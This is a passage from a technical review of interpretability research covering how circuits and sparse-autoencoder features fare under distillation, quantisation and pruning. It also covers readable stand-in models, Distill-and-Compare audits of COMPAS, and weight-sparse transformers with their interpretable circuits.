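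Kevin Wang and colleagues described how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, does this. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, according to *Circuit Condensation* (2026). Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has appeared twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) use this signal to make later heads attend less to John. The later heads, called name movers, then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Backup heads can do the same job if someone switches the name movers off.

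### GPT-2 and its distilled copy

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, looked for this circuit in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student. Its developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2, then trained it to predict text and to match GPT-2's probabilities. The comparison also included a second circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". Any number above 45 is a good answer.

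| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 33.0 | 49.3 |
| Indirect-object accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Average logit difference between the names | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Accuracy on years | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability given to later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

DistilGPT-2 lost GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects. Layer 9 of GPT-2 adds 2.74 to the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, while no layer of DistilGPT-2 adds more than 0.02. DistilGPT-2 picks the correct name 35.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so it systematically favours the wrong name. It may favour whichever name has appeared more often, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this.

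The ability to compare years survived better. The student gives later years 87.7% as much probability as the teacher does. This somewhat overstates how much of the ability remains, because a model that ignored the starting year would score about 0.5 if the starting years were spread evenly. Above that baseline, the student keeps about 70% of the teacher's score. The largest contributions come from layer 9 in GPT-2 and layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. One head in the student's layer 4 distributes its attention in nearly the same way as the comparison head in GPT-2's layer 9, with a correlation of 0.945.

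Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping, but the student may have inherited the head. Its layer 4 must have started as a copy of a teacher layer around 8 or 9, and the matching heads have the same index within their layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also verified only this match, not the whole chain from reading the year to producing an answer.

These results suggest that a circuit survives if its computation fits within the student's depth. Layer numbers alone can't explain the different outcomes, because both circuits use heads in layers 9 to 11 of the teacher. But the indirect-object circuit needs more sequential steps, so removing alternate layers may be more likely to break it. Testing that explanation would require many circuits of different lengths, and this study covers only two, in one pair of small models.

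The study also has no equally small model trained without a teacher. An ordinary six-layer model might fail in the same way, so the results don't show whether distillation or the loss of six layers destroyed the circuit. Perplexity rose by about 50%, so the case doesn't show that serious damage can escape ordinary tests either. A broad comparison of internals would have been more misleading than perplexity, because a standard similarity score for the activations of paired layers averaged 0.92 out of 1.

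### Features after rounding

Quantisation keeps every layer and head in place, but it may still change the features. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantised copies of each model, then passed both sets of activations through an existing sparse autoencoder trained on the original. Duan classed a feature as surviving if its activations in the two copies had a correlation above 0.9, damaged if the correlation was below 0.5, and degraded if it was in between.

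| Bits per weight | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: features damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

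At 7 bits, rounding degraded 18.7% of Gemma's active features while its perplexity improved. That improvement is suspicious because Gemma's original perplexity was 459 in this test and 46 in another that gave it more context, both very high for a model of its size. Even without the Gemma result, Pythia shows that features can degrade while perplexity changes little. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, but nearly 14% of its features fell below the threshold.

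The losses grow gradually because each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error. If that error acts like independent noise, the correlation is 1/√(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the size of the noise divided by the feature's own variation. A feature with an *r* of 0.1 at 8 bits would have a correlation of 0.995. At 6 bits *r* would be 0.4 and the correlation 0.93, and at 4 bits they would be 1.6 and 0.53. A weaker feature starts with a larger *r* and falls below 0.9 sooner. This matches what Duan found at 6 bits in Gemma, where 92% of the features with the highest peak activations survived, but only 5% of those with the lowest. (Each group was a quarter of the active features.)

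The 4-bit results probably show more damage than a well-made 4-bit model would have. Duan used plain rounding with one scale for each row of weights, not GPTQ, AWQ or separate scales for small blocks of weights. Gemma's perplexity rose by 46%, compared with 3% to 11% for the three 4-bit models in Rath and Maliakkal's study of stereotypes.

### How far to trust the autoencoder

An autoencoder trained on the original model can make a compressed copy look damaged when it has lost nothing. QuaRot's rotation of the residual stream is an extreme example, because by itself it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. After the rotation, the direction the old autoencoder uses for each feature would pick up a mixture of other features. Rotating the autoencoder in the same way would fix this.

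Thresholds can also exaggerate a small change. Gemma's autoencoders set a feature to zero when its activation is below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 5, a drop from 5.1 to 4.9 makes the feature appear to switch off, even though later layers may still be able to use it.

Training a new autoencoder on the compressed model and looking for the old features in it can overstate the damage even more. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, compressed stored activations from GPT-2 without changing the model's weights. After rounding from 32 to 16 bits, the original autoencoder still read every feature with a correlation above 0.9, but a new autoencoder trained on the rounded activations recovered only 60.6% of the features. Recovery was 70.5% when one value in a million was changed by the smallest possible amount, and 23.0% when the autoencoder was retrained on the original activations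 with a different random seed.

Most of the apparent loss in such a comparison can therefore come from the instability of autoencoder training. A retrained autoencoder is informative only alongside a baseline that shows how much changes with a new seed alone. Using the original autoencoder on the copy is a more direct test of whether an inspector can keep using the existing feature labels. Duan's results suggest that those labels become unreliable below 7 bits, even if the model still represents many of the features in some altered form.

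### Features after pruning

Duan found that pruning the smallest 16% to 18% of the weights damaged largely the same features as 6-bit rounding, which raised perplexity by about the same amount.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate autoencoders on original and pruned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and looked for matching directions. Wanda, a pruning method that takes account of the inputs to each weight, preserved more features than magnitude pruning. With 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights removed, 79% of features had a match after Wanda and 21% after magnitude pruning. With half of Llama 3.2 1B's weights removed, the figures were 71% and 51%.

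These percentages are probably too high. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure. The autoencoders for the original and pruned models apparently started from the same seed, so part of their agreement may come from the shared starting values. This could also explain the paper's most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. A feature that rarely activates gets few training updates, so its direction may stay close to where it started in both autoencoders. However, Duan used a fixed autoencoder, which avoids this problem, and also found that frequently active features were more vulnerable.

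Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's predictions. They switched off features one at a time, and the 100 best-preserved had almost exactly the same effect as the 100 worst-preserved. But the procedure also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. If the reconstruction error accounts for most of the measured effect, the test could hardly distinguish the two groups.

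#### Studies that find little change

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models worked about as well on the pruned models as newly trained ones. On the attention outputs of one Gemma layer, the old autoencoder scored 0.852 for preserving the model's predictions and the new one scored 0.824.

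Reconstruction error can stay low even if many individual features change, because a few strong features account for most of an activation vector. If a strong feature contributes 10 to the vector and a weak one contributes 1 in a perpendicular direction, losing the weak feature completely leaves only about 1% of the vector's squared size unexplained. In Yeung's experiments, reconstruction error stayed almost constant across several levels of compression while the share of features recovered fell from 60.6% to 37.6%.

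An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues recommend reusing existing autoencoders after Wanda pruning, partly because one of them left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained in a half-pruned Gemma 3 1B. But pruning had raised that model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text.

Other evidence that a model's internals stay stable under compression is equally coarse. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Singh and Sajjad, who found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation hardly changed the number of inactive neurons. That number can stay the same even if the active neurons respond to different things.

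### Images and text together

Similar changes appear in image models. An image classifier's prediction often comes with an attribution, a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Rabbi and colleagues (2026) in which even 8-bit rounding worsened the attributions of the classifier EfficientNet-B0, though its accuracy remained competitive. This finding may not apply to circuits or features in language models.

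Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared pruning with quantisation in BLIP-VQA and LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures. They compressed the parts that process the image, either by removing half the weights with the Wanda method or by rounding them to 4 bits. To find the important components, they used activation patching, which copies one component's activations from a run on the original picture into a run on an altered picture and measures how much this restores the original answer.

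The researchers conclude that pruning keeps the circuits but rotates the features, while quantisation changes the circuits but leaves the shared features better aligned. The claim about circuits needs qualification, because under both methods about 21 or 22 of the 25 most important components stayed in the top 25, although quantisation reordered them more. The clearest difference was among the 25 least important components, of which 15 to 18 stayed in the bottom 25 under pruning and only 5 to 7 under quantisation. Changes there probably have little effect on the model's answer.

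To compare features, Elluru and colleagues trained one autoencoder on both versions of a model together, so that each feature has one direction in the original and another in the copy. After pruning, the two versions shared 92% to 98% of features, but the average similarity of their directions was only 0.10 in BLIP-VQA and 0.47 in LLaVA, where 1 means identical. After quantisation, they shared 64% to 76%, with a similarity of about 0.7. The autoencoders had very little training data, from about 470 sets of pictures and questions, and many of their features never activated, so the exact figures are uncertain.

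A separate test on a larger LLaVA model used patching to identify the 30 components that seemed most important for refusing harmful requests. Pruning half the weights in those components reduced the refusal rate from 39.0% to 32.5%, almost the same as pruning randomly chosen components (32.6%). Even in the original model, the list of important components was a poor guide to the effect of pruning them.

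### Repair after damage

A compressed model can give the right answer even if compression has damaged the circuit that normally produces it, because other parts of the network may compensate. Gupta and colleagues measured this with the indirect-object task in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order.

Their method separates the heads that retrieve the right name from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that the model is about to produce. If damage weakens the retrieval heads, the copy-suppression heads have less signal to respond to and subtract less. This offsets part of the loss. Other heads and feed-forward layers may also contribute more. The accounting is

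harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the drop in the damaged heads' direct contribution to the logit difference, and the harm is the drop in the final logit difference. Release is the reduction in copy suppression, and backup is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers. The last term corrects for the rescaling the model applies just before computing the logits.

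At a deficit of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up about 0.55, so its preference for the right name ended up slightly stronger than before. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as harm. A second experiment used new prompts and deficits of about 0.8:

| Parameters | Deficit | Release | Backup | Normalisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
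| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The smallest model has more suppression to lose because its copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues propose that small models favour the answer too strongly in their middle layers and reduce this preference later, while large models need less of this correction. Measurements during training fit this idea but don't prove it.

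The large models still compensate. Preventing selected backup heads in Pythia-12B from adjusting increased the harm by another 0.30 logits. The net backup effect may be small because many heads respond and some of their changes cancel out.

Even the unrepaired harm is small in absolute terms. Pythia-12B's logit for the right name is normally 4.3 higher than its logit for the other name. Reducing that gap by 0.38 lowers the right name's probability, counting only the two names, from about 98.7% to 98.1%.

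The researchers switched heads off or weakened them in these experiments, but they found a similar trend when they rounded only the retrieval heads to 4 bits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B. In OPT, an older family from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. Pruning half of all heads gave a less consistent result. Repair declined with model size when the researchers searched up to 200,000 random patterns for ones that removed many of the best retrieval heads, but ordinary random patterns showed no steady trend. All these tests left the copy-suppression heads intact, whereas compressing a whole model would damage them too.

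The trend may also depend on the models' design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that circuits for this task and two others spread over tens to hundreds of heads in models where each head has its own keys and values, such as Pythia and OPT. It also reports that one or two heads performed most of the computation in models where groups of heads share keys and values, such as Llama 3. Gupta and colleagues also observed repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but they tested only one size, so their results don't show whether repair weakens with scale in such models.

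### Why larger models can still tolerate quantisation better

These results seem to conflict with the benchmark evidence that the same compression usually harms small models more than large ones. Duan also found more harm in the smaller model, with 4-bit rounding raising perplexity by 371% in Pythia-70M and by 46% in the much larger Gemma-2-2B, although these models come from different families.

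Both findings can hold because the harm depends on how much damage compression does and how much of it the rest of the network repairs. Gupta and colleagues deliberately compared models with similar amounts of damage. Benchmarks instead compare models at the same number of bits, which may damage a large model less. Suppose that 4-bit rounding lowers the contribution of a circuit by 1.0 logits in a small model and 0.4 in a large one. If 55% of that loss reaches the output in the small model and 91% in the large one, the small model loses 0.55 logits and the large one 0.36.

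The Pythia results don't show initial damage falling steadily with model size. Rounding retrieval heads to 4 bits never produced a deficit of 0.5 logits in the 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter models, but it did in the two larger ones. Compression might still do less initial damage to a larger model, because the model spreads a task over more heads (Pythia-410M has 98 retrieval heads and Pythia-12B has 389). If rounding errors in different heads are independent, the errors partly cancel when the heads' outputs are added. The paper's subtitle says that compression hurts more as language models scale, but an experiment with matched damage can't support a claim that broad.

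Weaker repair makes a large model's internals easier to study in one way, because damage to a circuit is more likely to affect the model's answers. A small model may pass the same test even when its retrieval heads are badly damaged.

### Which findings carry over

At 8 bits, most findings about a language model's features should carry over, because nearly all the features Duan measured kept their activation patterns. At 6 or 7 bits with plain rounding, findings about strong features are fairly safe, but those about weak ones need checking on the copy. At 4 bits, whether findings carry over depends on the rounding method. Plain rounding made most features unreadable with the original autoencoder, and none of these studies measured individual features in language models quantised with GPTQ or AWQ.

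An autoencoder trained on the original model may still reconstruct the activations well after half the model's weights are pruned, but this doesn't show that each feature's label is still accurate or that the model still works. The important components may stay the same while the directions of their features change, so anyone who wants to detect or alter a particular feature should find its direction again in the compressed model.

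The case for analysing a compressed model from scratch is strongest when it has been distilled into fewer layers. DistilGPT-2 kept part of one GPT-2 circuit and lost another, and its fluent text and overall similarity to GPT-2 did not show which was lost. Until researchers have compared more pairs of models, it is best to treat a circuit found in the teacher as a hypothesis about the student.

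## Simple stand-ins and sparsely connected models

The student in distillation can be a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, instead of a neural network, in the hope that it will explain decisions that are hard to follow in the teacher. Another way to get a readable model is to train a transformer with nearly all its weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. A readable student can also need little compute to run, but sparsely connected transformers need far more compute than ordinary ones.

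### Soft decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a short series of decisions, and a person can explain the answer by following the path from the root to a leaf. But trees usually generalise less well than neural networks, partly because few training examples reach each lower branch. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained trees to imitate networks, aiming for some of a network's accuracy in a readable form.

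At each branching point, their tree multiplies an image's pixels by a list of learned weights, called a filter, and adds the results and a constant. A logistic function turns this sum, *s*, into a probability of going right, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). A sum of 2, for example, gives 88% for the right branch and 12% for the left. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds a set of probabilities for the ten digits that is the same for every image. Because each decision is a probability rather than a hard yes or no, gradient descent can train all the filters and leaves together.

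Once trained, the tree gives the answer of its most probable leaf. A tree of depth eight has 255 filters, but explaining one answer takes only the eight on the path to that leaf. A person can view each filter as a picture. In one smaller tree, a filter that separates 3s from 8s responds to ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. Averaging the answers of all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then the explanation involves every filter in the tree.

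| Task | Tree trained on true labels | Distilled tree | Neural teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect Four games | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on digits, but only a sixth of it on letters. Even on digits, the distilled tree made four times as many errors as the network. However, Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to make the decisions in place of the network, so its explanation is exact. They also expected it to be much faster in many cases. A tree can therefore be both fast and readable if the task is simple enough, but classifying digits and letters is far simpler than predicting text.

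Finding a good decision tree from a network's outputs alone can take an impractical amount of computation. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that avoids this by also using the network's internal activations. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. The algorithm relies on the activations representing the tree's partial paths linearly, so it suits networks that already compute something like a tree.

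### Studying a closed model through an imitation

Auditors often can't replace a model, or even send it new inputs. Police forces and lenders, for example, use secret models to score people's risk of reoffending or defaulting on a loan. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) audits such models using only records of each person's characteristics, score and later outcome. It trains one readable model to imitate the scores and another of the same type to predict the outcomes. Where the two models differ, the outcomes may not justify the scores.

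Both models add up a separate contribution from each characteristic and can include extra terms for pairs of characteristics. An auditor can therefore plot the contribution of age as a curve for each model and subtract one curve from the other. Because the method covers every characteristic in the records, the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which ones to check for bias.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. The first was a proposed formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The imitation recovered these numbers and gave no weight to any other characteristic. The second was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The imitation relied on the eight characteristics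 that the police said they used, and not on eight others, including race and sex.

They then examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Previous offences had a similar effect in both models. But the model imitating COMPAS gave African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes seemed to warrant.

This finding is uncertain because the model imitated COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more complex models did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that the records lacked something COMPAS uses. They tested this by checking whether the two models tended to make errors on the same people, as they should if a missing characteristic affects both the score and the outcome. The correlation between the models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and close to zero for the other three scores in the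 study. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem. The apparent effect of race could therefore partly reflect a missing characteristic that is correlated with race. The outcomes may also be biased, since they can reflect past discrimination.

### Good agreement on familiar data, poor agreement on new data

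In the COMPAS case, the imitation's visible failure was at least a warning. A stand-in can also match the original almost perfectly in tests and still mislead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers then simplified the vectors that the second attention layer compares to determine where to attend, keeping only the strongest directions from a singular value decomposition.

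With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still generalised almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which separates depth 3 from depth 4 but not from depth 5. Finer distinctions depend on weaker directions that the simplification removed.

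In another simplification, the researchers replaced the attention pattern with one that puts all the attention on the highest-scoring token. The error was in the opposite direction this time. The stand-in closely matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so a close match on one kind of new data does not guarantee a close match on another.

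Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one head at a time preserved fewer of the original model's correct predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code, where simplifying a single head lowered agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to copy earlier text, like the second head in the "Tamsin Okoro" example.

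The models were small, and the researchers simplified one part of a network at a time instead of training a separate student. But separate students can fail in the same way. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model imitated a neural network that predicts house prices in California. Both models were trained on homes in the middle 80% of the income range. For the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes, the linear model's fidelity score fell to 0.289, where 1 is a perfect match.

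Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether open language models can stand in for closed ones. It removes parts of the input one at a time to measure how much each part matters to each model, then compares how well pairs of models agree on which parts matter with how well they agree on predictions. Agreement was higher on predictions in 360 of 385 comparisons. The test needs only output probabilities, so an auditor could run it on a closed model before relying on a stand-in.

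Friedman and colleagues expect that building the stand-in from more varied data would help in some cases, but it may still miss features that the model represents weakly and needs only in rare situations. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines the problem in dictionaries of features, such as those of sparse autoencoders. On new kinds of input, a model's activations may lie along directions that the dictionary never learned to reconstruct. The paper proves that, for a dictionary matched to the original data, this misalignment grows at most in proportion to a measure of how much the activations have changed. It proposes adapting the dictionary to the new inputs, which requires knowing what they are like. The problem disappears only if the readable model makes the decisions itself, as Frosst and Hinton intended for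 their trees.

### Training a transformer with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the language model itself easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many entries, which should reduce superposition.

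Each training step updates all the weights, then sets all but the largest in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with every weight in use, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains, so a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix would keep about 4,200 of its 4.2 million weights. Pruning for speed often removes only half of the weights. Sparse routing in a mixture of experts uses few of the model's weights for each token, but almost none of the model's weights are zero.

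To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or nodes, that could do it. Nodes include single neurons and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A learned switch for each node either leaves it on or freezes it at its average activation. Training adjusts the switches so that the model keeps as few nodes as possible while still predicting the right answer well. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

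Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the full model also depends on those nodes.

For a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the model wider improved both its predictions and its readability. This fits the suggestion from the toy-model work that a small network combines features that a larger, sparser one could represent separately. The wider model also takes more space to store unless the software avoids storing the zeros.

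#### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
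2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value there favours a double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and the parts of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections, the researchers think someone could have found this circuit by following them, without choosing the task first. Some, but not all, of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

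#### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. An early attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A later head predicts two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

This explanation predicts that the model will mistake some long nested lists for simple ones. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model is right both times. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly predict a single bracket.

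Gao and colleagues found this failure on long lists in both the pruned circuit and the full model. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score on familiar examples, because the circuit correctly predicted the model's behaviour on a new kind of input, which the simplified models in the bracket experiments could not do reliably.

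### What the readable circuits cost

Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient, because training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for a dense model of comparable ability. As in unstructured pruning, the zeros are scattered, so the chip's fastest units can't skip them. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on those units, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, which can skip zeros. In the group's tests, using the slower units was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Training also takes extra computation because the software must calculate updates for all the weights before it can decide which to keep.

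The researchers have not managed to keep sparsely connected models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones. A researcher needed roughly a day to explain each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit was harder to explain than its short description suggests. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217 connections. Circuits for complex behaviour could be far too large for people to read without automated help.

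The number of edges is also only a rough measure of readability. Some nodes still mix several concepts, and others carry information in how strongly they activate as well as in whether they activate. The circuits fail a stricter test, in which any two activations with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable.

### Bridges to existing models

Because weight-sparse models require too much compute to replace ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense one, with a bridge between the two before each attention and feed-forward layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and the other converts them back.

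Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrid models that start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions. This encourages the two networks to perform matching computations at each layer, whereas ordinary distillation only requires their outputs to match.

The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that represents the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single", then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's prediction shifted as expected, though less strongly.

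These results show that a change chosen in the readable sparse model can steer the dense one, but they don't show that both use the same circuit. The sparse model is again a stand-in, so it could diverge from the dense model on unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and suggest building sparse models for narrow but important subjects such as deception or refusal.

### Explaining one weight at a time

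The circuits in these studies depend on tasks that researchers chose in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead took single nonzero weights from feed-forward layers and tried to describe when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. For example, one weight in a model trained on stories mattered mostly around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

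A good rule must cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the rest. To check this, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. If the first test restores 90% of the lost performance and the second restores 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 and passes their threshold of 0.75. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

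| Model | Rules that pass on the text used to write them | On new text | Under a stricter test on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model of the same design | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where the sparse model had about six times as many explained weights under the strictest test. Nearly all the rules that seemed to work for Pythia failed the stricter test, which shows why testing on new text matters. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the network computes with it.

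### Breaking up the weights of an ordinary model

Other researchers look for readable parts in the weights of an existing model, which avoids training a sparse one from scratch. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and can each span several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in scattered places, one component should ideally contain all of it, and removing that component should change the network's output only on texts that use the fact.

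Braun and colleagues' method trains the components towards three goals: they must sum to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, involving few layers and few directions within each layer. To limit how many are needed, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top few, and adjusts those to reproduce the original output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks almost exactly, but they had not yet applied it to realistic models.

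Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, adapted a compression technique that works on much larger models. They replace a weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. In low-rank factorisation, each component of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 connections. With sparse factors, a component might connect to 20 inputs and 20 outputs, leaving only 40 connections to examine. The zeros are essential, because exact factorisations without them did not produce equally compact circuits.

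In tests on GPT-2 and several Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, the method matched the accuracy of trained replacements while using less than 1% as much data. Its circuits also needed fewer connections to perform tasks such as choosing the right name or a later year. However, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time in the Qwen models. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices only in the small GPT-2, where they also had to retrain the nonzero values. The factors normally depend on calibration data, as in SparseGPT and Wanda. A version that uses no calibration data can waste nonzero weights on directions the model hardly uses.

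### The shortest accurate explanation

These methods all look for few parts and few connections, on the assumption that a shorter explanation is easier to understand. Minimum description length, a principle from statistics, makes this idea precise. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to explanations of neural networks:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour

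For the bracket model, the explanation "it counts open brackets" is short but needs a correction for long lists. "It averages a bracket signal over the text and applies a threshold" is slightly longer but doesn't need that correction. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the errors and choose the simplest explanation within it, because minimising the combined length of the explanation and its corrections could favour a very short explanation with many errors. They also require the explanation to be accurate for each part of the model, since two models can give the same outputs by different methods.

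The length of an explanation depends on who has to understand it, so a model's file size is a poor measure of it. Quantisation, for example, shrinks the file but leaves all the connections in place. With a weight-sparse transformer, a reader may need to follow only nine connections to understand how the model does a task, even though it takes hundreds of times as much computation to run as a comparable dense model.

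## Whether experts and modules are easier to understand

Researchers explain a weight-sparse transformer by following individual connections. For a modular network, it may be enough to describe what each module does as a whole. People who call modular networks easier to understand can mean that each neuron responds to fewer unrelated concepts, that a person can describe what each module does, or that someone can predict the whole network's behaviour from those descriptions. One of these can be true without the others. For example, we may know that a neuron responds only to digits without knowing what its expert does with them. Even with a good description of every expert, we may not be able to predict what happens when eight of them run together.

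### What experts might specialise in

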